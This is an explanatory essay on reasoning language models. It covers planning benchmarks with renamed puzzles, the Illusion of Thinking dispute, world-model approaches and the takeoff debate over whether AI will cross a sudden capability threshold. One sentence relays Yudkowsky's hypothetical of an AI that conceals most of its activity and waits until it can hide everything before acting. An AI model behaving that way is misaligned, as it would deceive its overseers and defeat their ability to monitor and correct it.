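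R1-Zero wrote out its reasoning before training as well as after, so its improvement needs another explanation. It learned from the checked answers which ways of reasoning worked, including when to use more tokens and go back over a mistake. The trained model also used more computation, but DeepSeek didn't measure how much of the gain came from longer chains and how much from better ones. Reinforcement learning isn't always necessary. DeepSeek trained smaller models to imitate about 800,000 of its examples, most of them reasoning that led to correct answers, and they outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

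Rothschild writes in his note of May 2026 that reasoning models support his view of language as a medium of thought. He had named logic, mathematics and long arguments as weaknesses of language models, and models have since improved greatly at the first two by writing more before they answer. This is good evidence that language is a convenient medium for a system that has already learned it, but weaker evidence that the medium has to be language, because the small experiments with continuous thoughts used far fewer resources than companies have put into reasoning models.

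Training on checked answers is a more plausible way to unlock general ability in a language model than prompting it to show its working. DeepSeek used this training to make an already fairly capable base model much better at mathematics, programming and science. But the training included questions from all three fields, and DeepSeek needed a different kind of reward to make its R1 model much better at open-ended requests.

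## Planning puzzles with the words changed

Reasoning models are trained heavily on mathematics and programming, so their high scores may depend partly on how familiar the problems look. Researchers can check this by changing the words of a problem while keeping its logic. They have often used Blocksworld, an old AI puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time and never taking a block that has another on top of it.

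Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) made Blocksworld part of *PlanBench*, a collection of planning tests. It includes a "mystery" version with the same logic but misleading names. Here is a three-block problem in both forms:

| | Ordinary version | Mystery version |
|---|---|---|
| Start | B is on C. A and C are on the table. A and B are clear. The hand is empty. | b craves c. Planet a, planet c. Province a, province b. Harmony. |
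| Goal | C is on A | c craves a |
| Step 1 | Unstack B from C | Feast b from c |
| Step 2 | Put down B | Succumb b |
| Step 3 | Pick up C | Attack c |
| Step 4 | Stack C on A | Overcome c from a |

Every prompt includes the full rules. In the ordinary version, the solver can pick up a block only if the block is clear and on the table, and the hand is empty. In the mystery version, the solver can attack an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of it, and there is "harmony". Someone who follows these rules can find the plan without knowing what the words stand for.

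A conventional program checks whether each plan works, and the plan doesn't have to be the shortest. GPT-4 got credit for a six-step plan that moved one block unnecessarily, though four steps would have been enough.

### From GPT-4 to o1

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. It solved 210 in the ordinary version and one in the mystery version. When they asked it to write out the state of the blocks before and after each move, it solved 214 and 54. They concluded that GPT-4 was probably matching patterns, since a system that reasoned about the rules shouldn't be affected by new names.

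In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) repeated the test on later models and compared them with Fast Downward, a classical planning program that searches systematically through possible sequences of actions.

| Solver | Ordinary version | Mystery version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 63% | 0.8% |
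| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the mystery problems when the prompt explained that "attack" meant picking up a block and defined every other term too, so not understanding the strange words wasn't the only reason it failed. It could translate between the two versions and solve some ordinary problems, but it could rarely do both in one answer.

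o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's first reasoning model, did much better. It even solved 37% of the problems when random strings of letters and digits replaced the names. But its success depended on the length of the plan. On 110 ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps, it scored only 24%. It also took about 40 seconds for each of the short ordinary problems, while Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second.

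### Results for newer models

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, running an elevator and delivering packages. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. The models read the tasks in a formal planning language and could not use other software. The renamed version replaced every name with a random string. The strongest classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes per task.

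| Solver | All 360 tasks, ordinary names | All 360, random names | 45 Blocksworld tasks, ordinary names | 45 Blocksworld, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

The gap has nearly disappeared for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026. It solved 6% fewer tasks with random names, compared with 26% fewer for GPT-5 and 41% fewer for R1. Models can now write long plans too. Several produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps for the elevator puzzle.

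Gemini 3.1 Pro may have remembered some of the puzzles. Its written reasoning often identified Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure alone, but never the remaining four. When the words were changed, it lost seven of the 104 tasks it had solved in the recognised domains and seven of the 141 it had solved in the others. If this recognition explained its success, it should have lost many more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise.

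Random strings have no misleading meanings, so they don't test whether a model can ignore what "attack" normally means. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used PlanBench's mystery version, which has misleading names. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the mystery Blocksworld problems, and GPT-5.4 solved 33%. On delivery puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% with ordinary names and 98% with misleading ones, while GPT-5.4 fell from 49% to 7%.

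Another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded these plans. Its marks for the same GPT-5.4 plans varied by 6 to 10 percentage points on these three tests, too little to explain a drop of 42 points. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5, so its low scores may reflect how long it reasoned before answering rather than a loss of ability. Whatever the cause, a recent model can still depend heavily on familiar words.

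### How familiar words interfere

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested how misleading names affect QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. They rewrote four-block problems with 15 sets of names. QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary problems but between 5% and 47% of the renamed ones, depending on the set. It did worst when the new names were related to each other in a different way from the originals, as "plant" and "harvest" are, and better when they were an incoherent mixture. The words' usual meanings therefore seem to hinder the model, as well as failing to help it.

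The researchers then recorded QwQ's internal state whenever it wrote the name of an action. They subtracted the average state for all the actions to isolate what was distinctive about each one. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, the states for "attack" and the words that replaced "pick up" in other sets became more alike. QwQ was building a representation of the action that depended less on its name.

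These changes helped QwQ solve the problems. When Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted internal states from late in successful solutions into the early stages of new ones, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. QwQ's base model adapted in nearly the same way when it read QwQ's reasoning. So the model could already attach a new meaning to a word after pretraining, and training in reasoning taught it to write enough text to use that ability.

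Renaming doesn't always make a puzzle new to a model, however. When random strings replaced the names, QwQ still identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and used only about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000, probably because its training data included a similar version.

People also reason less well without familiar content. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most choose wrongly. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, most choose correctly, although the logic is the same. So if a model does worse when a puzzle is reworded, that doesn't show that it can't reason.

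GPT-4's fall from 35% to almost nothing is still hard to dismiss. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld problem each, and 39 solved it, but this human baseline didn't include the mystery version. People would probably find that version harder too, though they could work through the rules slowly with pen and paper. Newer models do something similar, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were random.

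### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models' accuracy collapses once a puzzle becomes complex enough. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

Alex Lawsen replied that some of the models had reached their output limits. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. At ten tokens per move, the answer would take more than 300,000 tokens, which was more than those models could write. But according to La Malfa and colleagues, influential papers had reported that models couldn't solve towers of more than six discs. Seven discs take only 127 moves, so output limits can't explain failures at that size.

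Small mistakes might explain the failures on long puzzles. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 127 moves without a mistake only 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁷ ≈ 0.28). A model could therefore fail most long puzzles while understanding every rule. It would still be unreliable, because a good planner also has to notice and correct its mistakes.

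Lawsen also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat, had no solution. Marking a model's answers to these puzzles as failures does not measure its reasoning. But recognising that a puzzle is impossible is a useful test in itself, and early reasoning models were bad at it. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, it identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full but useless plan for 54.

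When Lawsen let models write a short program to print the moves for the Tower of Hanoi, the models succeeded on sizes they had supposedly been unable to solve. This shows they could state the right procedure even if they couldn't carry it out move by move. However, the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could remember the program without being able to work out a procedure for an unfamiliar puzzle.

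Later results are evidence against a general collapse. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, writing out its plans without help, solved 73% of Tower of Hanoi problems across a range of sizes. Apple's paper was right that the models of early 2025 were fragile, but it didn't identify a limit that all reasoning models share.

### What models still get wrong

PlanBench is no longer good evidence that language models can't plan, but their planning is still uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of Corrêa's 45 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, while a widely used classical planner solved 34. It also trailed all three classical planners at running an elevator and at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Corrêa and colleagues add that classical planners keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan and use far less energy.

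A language model also can't guarantee that its plan will work. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that connecting o1 to a program that checks its answers provides this guarantee and improves its performance. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

Some apparent failures come from the tests. GPT-5.4 scored only 5% at planning trips between cities, but the answer key counted a day of travel as a day spent in both cities. La Malfa and colleagues found that other OpenAI models counted the travel day only towards the city of departure, which is a sensible reading.

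### Joining language to a model of the world

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks we should expect this unevenness from systems that learn mainly by finding patterns in text. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he points out that GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME mathematics contest but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. He argues that mice and infants can model their surroundings and choose actions without language. He would therefore start with a system that has these abilities, then add language to make it more flexible.

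Tenenbaum proposes modelling the world with probabilistic programs, which describe how events come about and how likely each one is. A computer can run such a program forwards to simulate what might happen, or use observed results to infer their probable causes. As he describes *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), Lio Wong and colleagues use a language model to translate sentences into such programs. Separate software then does the reasoning, so a small language model may be enough.

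Suppose Sam's team wins a canoe race, and we want to know whether Sam is strong. The program starts with a 50% chance that Sam is strong, and assumes that Sam's team wins 80% of races if so and 40% if not. The win raises the probability that Sam is strong to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67%

If we then learn that someone on the other team was ill, the win is weaker evidence that Sam is strong. If his team's chance of winning was, say, 90% if he is strong and 70% if he is weak, the probability that he is strong is only 56%. The program can make this adjustment only if it includes illness, which whoever wrote it may not have thought of.

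Tenenbaum's group has built a prototype to deal with such surprises. In it, a language model suggests which factors matter and how they might be connected, then writes a small program for each situation. When the prototype was given match results and unexpected facts, such as a player having slept badly, its judgements were closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words alone.

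In another experiment, a language model turned descriptions of red and yellow blocks on a table into simulations of what would fall if someone bumped the table. The simulations predicted people's judgements almost as well as a similar model that started from images. Tenenbaum contrasts this result with a study from January 2025, in which models that take in images could name the colours of blocks but struggled to match people's judgements of whether a stack was stable. But those models are now old, and interpreting an image is a different task from interpreting a description.

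Tenenbaum admits that researchers wrote at least part of the program in each area where this approach predicts human reasoning well. He calls the prototype that writes its own programs preliminary. It also relies on a language model for the information that illness or lack of sleep affects a race, so much of its breadth still comes from text.

Planning puzzles are a simpler way to test combining a language model with separate reasoning software. La Malfa and colleagues had language models translate each problem into a formal planning language, then let a classical planner solve it. This raised GPT-5.4's score on mystery Blocksworld from 33% to 100%. GPT-5.4 must have understood the renamed rules well enough to write them down correctly, so its difficulty was in finding the plan. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing, because it already scored 97%. On Sokoban problems with long corridors, the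 method lowered Gemini's score from 76% to 68%.

Better reasoning models have therefore removed much of separate software's accuracy advantage on puzzles with complete rules, though the software is still cheaper and more dependable. Tenenbaum's programs are meant for situations with incomplete rules and uncertain evidence, and he evaluates them mainly by how closely they match human judgement. A model could solve every Blocksworld problem and still misjudge how much can be inferred about Sam from a win against a sick opponent.

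## Was language the human threshold, and is there an equivalent in AI?

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and their brains are still similar. Yet humans have built nuclear power stations and travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. One explanation is that a small change gave our ancestors general intelligence. If so, AI developers may come across a similar change.

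### The argument from chimpanzees

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats this as a question about how much ability an investment in thinking returns, and whether a mind can use that ability to make itself smarter. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published an influential argument against the comparison with chimpanzees, and he and Yudkowsky later debated the comparison in writing (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

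Yudkowsky argues that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and that skill at metallurgy or nuclear physics never helped our ancestors have more children. The brain people now use for both evolved in ancestors who made handaxes and tried to outwit one another. He concludes that if a few genes opened up so many subjects at once, some small changes to a mind's design must have very wide effects, and AI research could come across one.

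Language has no special place in this argument. Yudkowsky suggests that the human brain might have added reflection to the perception, concepts and memory that chimpanzees already have. He mentions written language only as a later invention that, like science, helped improvements build on one another.

Rothschild reviews several candidates proposed by other researchers. Elizabeth Spelke favours language, because it lets people combine information from separate mental systems, such as those for places and objects. Michael Tomasello instead emphasises shared intentionality, the ability to pursue a goal jointly with someone else, and Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues propose a talent for symbols that came before language. So there may have been a human threshold that had little to do with language.

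### What natural selection rewarded

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) accepts that human abilities grew abruptly but doubts that this tells us much about AI. Chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at technology or science, so selection did not favour those skills. Accumulating knowledge helps a whole group, whereas selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching others. A simple, powerful change could therefore go unused for a very long time. AI developers are always looking for ways to make their systems more useful, so Christiano expects them to find such changes early, while the systems are still weak, and expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily as a result.

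Yudkowsky replied that this shows only that AI might progress smoothly. A small difference in design can have a huge effect, just as a chain reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average but grows if each produces 1.001. He also pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

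When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated in September 2021, Codex was new. Christiano thought it was not yet useful, but expected coding assistants to improve gradually and to speed up programming a great deal before AI did anything more drastic. Yudkowsky expected progress to come in jumps, but he was reluctant to make precise predictions about the years before AI became extremely powerful, which makes his view harder to test.

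In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo finds Christiano's argument plausible but far from conclusive. He thinks chimpanzees have good general and social skills but lack cultural ones, such as language, imitation and teaching. By his own very rough estimate, there is a 45% chance that this is mainly because selection didn't favour cultural skills directly, and a 40% chance that it is because such skills aren't much use until a species is already fairly intelligent.

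One reason for the 40% is Lewis and Laland's work on how accurately skills are copied. If each learner in a chain has a probability p of copying a skill correctly, it takes an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts for someone to get it wrong. That is 10 attempts when p is 90%, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. A species that gradually got better at explaining things could therefore start to accumulate culture quite suddenly. Language could have been the human threshold in this sense without any abrupt change in the brain.

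In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts says it is unclear whether people outdo apes because individual people are far more intelligent or because groups of people are, thanks to innovations such as language. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes humans' leap past apes to causes specific to evolution, since most of what an animal learned in its lifetime used to be lost when it died.

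If Pope and AI Impacts are right, language models already have most of the benefit that humans got from crossing the threshold, because pretraining gives them what earlier generations wrote down. The human case would then be weak evidence that models will make a second leap. But a version of the old limit remains, since a model with fixed weights doesn't keep what it works out in one conversation for use in the next.

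### What models can show about the first speakers

Rothschild takes language models as proof that learning a language from a great deal of text can, by itself, produce significant cognitive abilities. He concludes only that language makes some kinds of inference much easier for people, which is compatible with the aphasia studies.

The possibility proof counts against an older theory by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that nobody could learn a language without already having an inner one to think in. An untrained network has no inner language, yet it learns to reason from text. Rothschild adds that there is little evidence for a general inner language in people either. If people don't have one, a language they learn could serve as one.

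Extending this to human origins is harder, because the first speakers had no such text to learn from and presumably few words. Rothschild recognises that models benefit from a large amount of information expressed in language, not from the language alone.

He thinks language may have recorded some concepts that people already had and helped to create others. In his example, number, people seem to grasp quantities below four, and the idea of a greater number, without language, but exact larger quantities seem to require symbols. We can't learn from models which concepts people already had and which language helped to create.

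If a vocabulary takes many generations to build, the earliest vocabularies would have given children only a small part of what they now get from learning to talk. Language could still have been the threshold, but most of its benefits would have arrived slowly.

Lupyan and colleagues predict that AI systems trained without language could develop the kinds of intelligence that other animals have, but would struggle with analogies, a sophisticated understanding of other minds, and skills unrelated to survival. Testing this prediction would provide good evidence about the value of a mature language. To learn about the beginnings of language, researchers could start with agents that have none, let them invent signals and pass them on to new agents, and check whether each generation gets better at problems that involve no communication.

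### What would count as an unlock

A change counts as an unlock only if it produces gains well above the previous trend in several abilities that have little in common. AI Impacts measures a jump by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. A 2007 jump in the ratings of chess programs equalled a little over five years of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had confirmed only about five of them.

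Many claims about sudden progress in language models are about what happens as the models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. In many of the paper's examples, scores stay near chance over a range of sizes and then rise steeply, but the size at which they rise varies by task. Three-digit addition began to work in a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights, while judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences took the largest PaLM, with 540 billion. Even if all these jumps are real, they look more like many separate thresholds than a single one.

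Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for sums that were nearly right, scores improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of marking, neither of which gives partial credit.

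The jumps still matter, because a sum with one wrong digit is usually useless. In Yudkowsky's more worrying example, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. Some changes are also abrupt on a continuous measure, such as the visible drop in the average penalty when induction heads form. But a jump in a pass-or-fail score is poor evidence that the underlying ability jumped.

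### The capability index

Combining many tests reduces the influence of any one test's scoring method. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that the difference between them best predicts the model's score on that benchmark. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between index scores are meaningful. The table shows the highest index score at six dates and the average rate of increase since the previous date, using data from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

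| Model | Released | Score | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.9 | 26 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 is the best candidate for a similar threshold in AI. o1-preview scored 5.9 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out twelve weeks earlier. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 a year before that. At 15 points a year, the best score would rise about 3.5 points in twelve weeks, so o1-preview was only about two months ahead of the trend.

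However, o1-preview and its successors helped produce that faster trend, so the trend isn't a fair guide to what people should have expected at the time. At the old rate of 8 points a year, o1-preview's gain of 5.9 points would have taken about nine months, which puts it six months ahead. If we include o1, the best score rose by 12.3 points in under six months. That would have taken about a year and a half at the old rate, which puts o1 roughly a year ahead.

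The estimate also depends on which model we start from. The best score had risen slowly in the fifteen months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the later gain may have made up for that slow period. If we extend the old rate from GPT-4 instead, o1 was only 2.7 points above the line, or about four months ahead. All these estimates are far below the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts has in mind, though measuring jumps in years makes them look small in a fast-moving field.

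It is also possible that reasoning models increased the rate of progress without causing one large jump. Epoch estimates that progress sped up in April 2024, a few months before o1-preview, but an estimate based on a small number of leading models could easily be off by that much. Longer training runs and better data may also have contributed.

The index also summarises each model in a single number, so a large gain in mathematics and programming can look the same as a smaller gain in everything. DeepSeek's results suggest that reasoning training raised scores far more in contest mathematics than on general exam questions.

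### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts that length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It grew about sixtyfold in 29 months, doubling about every five months.

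Progress on this measure has also sped up. The doubling time was about 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but 89 days for models released since 2024. A one-time advance would more naturally produce a jump, after which growth returned to its old rate. But a change that kept yielding gains as companies invested more in it, as reinforcement learning has, could raise the growth rate itself. METR's series is therefore consistent with reasoning models having mattered a great deal, but it can't separate their effect from the effects of other changes.

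Whether growth looks smooth depends on the scale. On a scale of doublings, an increase from one minute to two counts as much as one from four hours to eight, though an employer might care only about the second. The tasks are also weak evidence of how well models handle jokes, diagnosis or other minds. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in 2026, so METR could fail to measure a sudden jump beyond it.

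Coding assistants have so far improved over several years and many releases, which looks more like what Christiano expected in 2021. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who thinks steady progress could come before a sudden leap.

### One unlock or several partial ones

Neither series provides much evidence about the earlier candidates, in-context learning and instruction tuning. The scores in the table start with GPT-4, which came after both, and METR's tasks are too narrow to show a broad change. Average scores rose steadily with size across the smaller versions of GPT-3, although Yudkowsky remarks that many abilities seemed to appear at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Instruction tuning mostly made it easier to use what the models had already learned in pretraining.

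These changes also depended on growth in data and computation. Examples and written steps helped larger models more, and reinforcement learning needs a base model that is already fairly capable. AI therefore seems to have had several partial unlocks rather than one, each drawing on abilities that had built up gradually.

Ngo explains why this arrangement could still produce surprises. If computation and ideas each make the other more valuable, an idea has a larger effect the later someone finds it. Wei's team published its study of written steps about two years after GPT-3. If nobody had thought of the method until models were a hundred times larger, it might have looked like a much bigger advance. Two years is short compared with the millions of years that apes went without language, which supports Christiano's view that developers find useful changes quickly. But the delay also shows that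 a simple and powerful change can go unnoticed for a while, even when many people are looking.

Ngo also doubts the contrast with evolution, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, not to translate or add, and hoped that other skills would follow. Natural selection also rewarded one thing and produced others. As long as developers train systems on whatever is easiest to measure, some unintended abilities may appear, perhaps suddenly.

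An AI that speeds up AI research would be a different kind of threshold, and Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile fits this one best. Christiano expects even this to happen gradually. He suggests AI might first double the speed of the whole field, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that. AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else. The capability index shows little sign of such a loop so far. Its best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the average since April 2024. But a feedback loop that started recently might not show up in the index yet.
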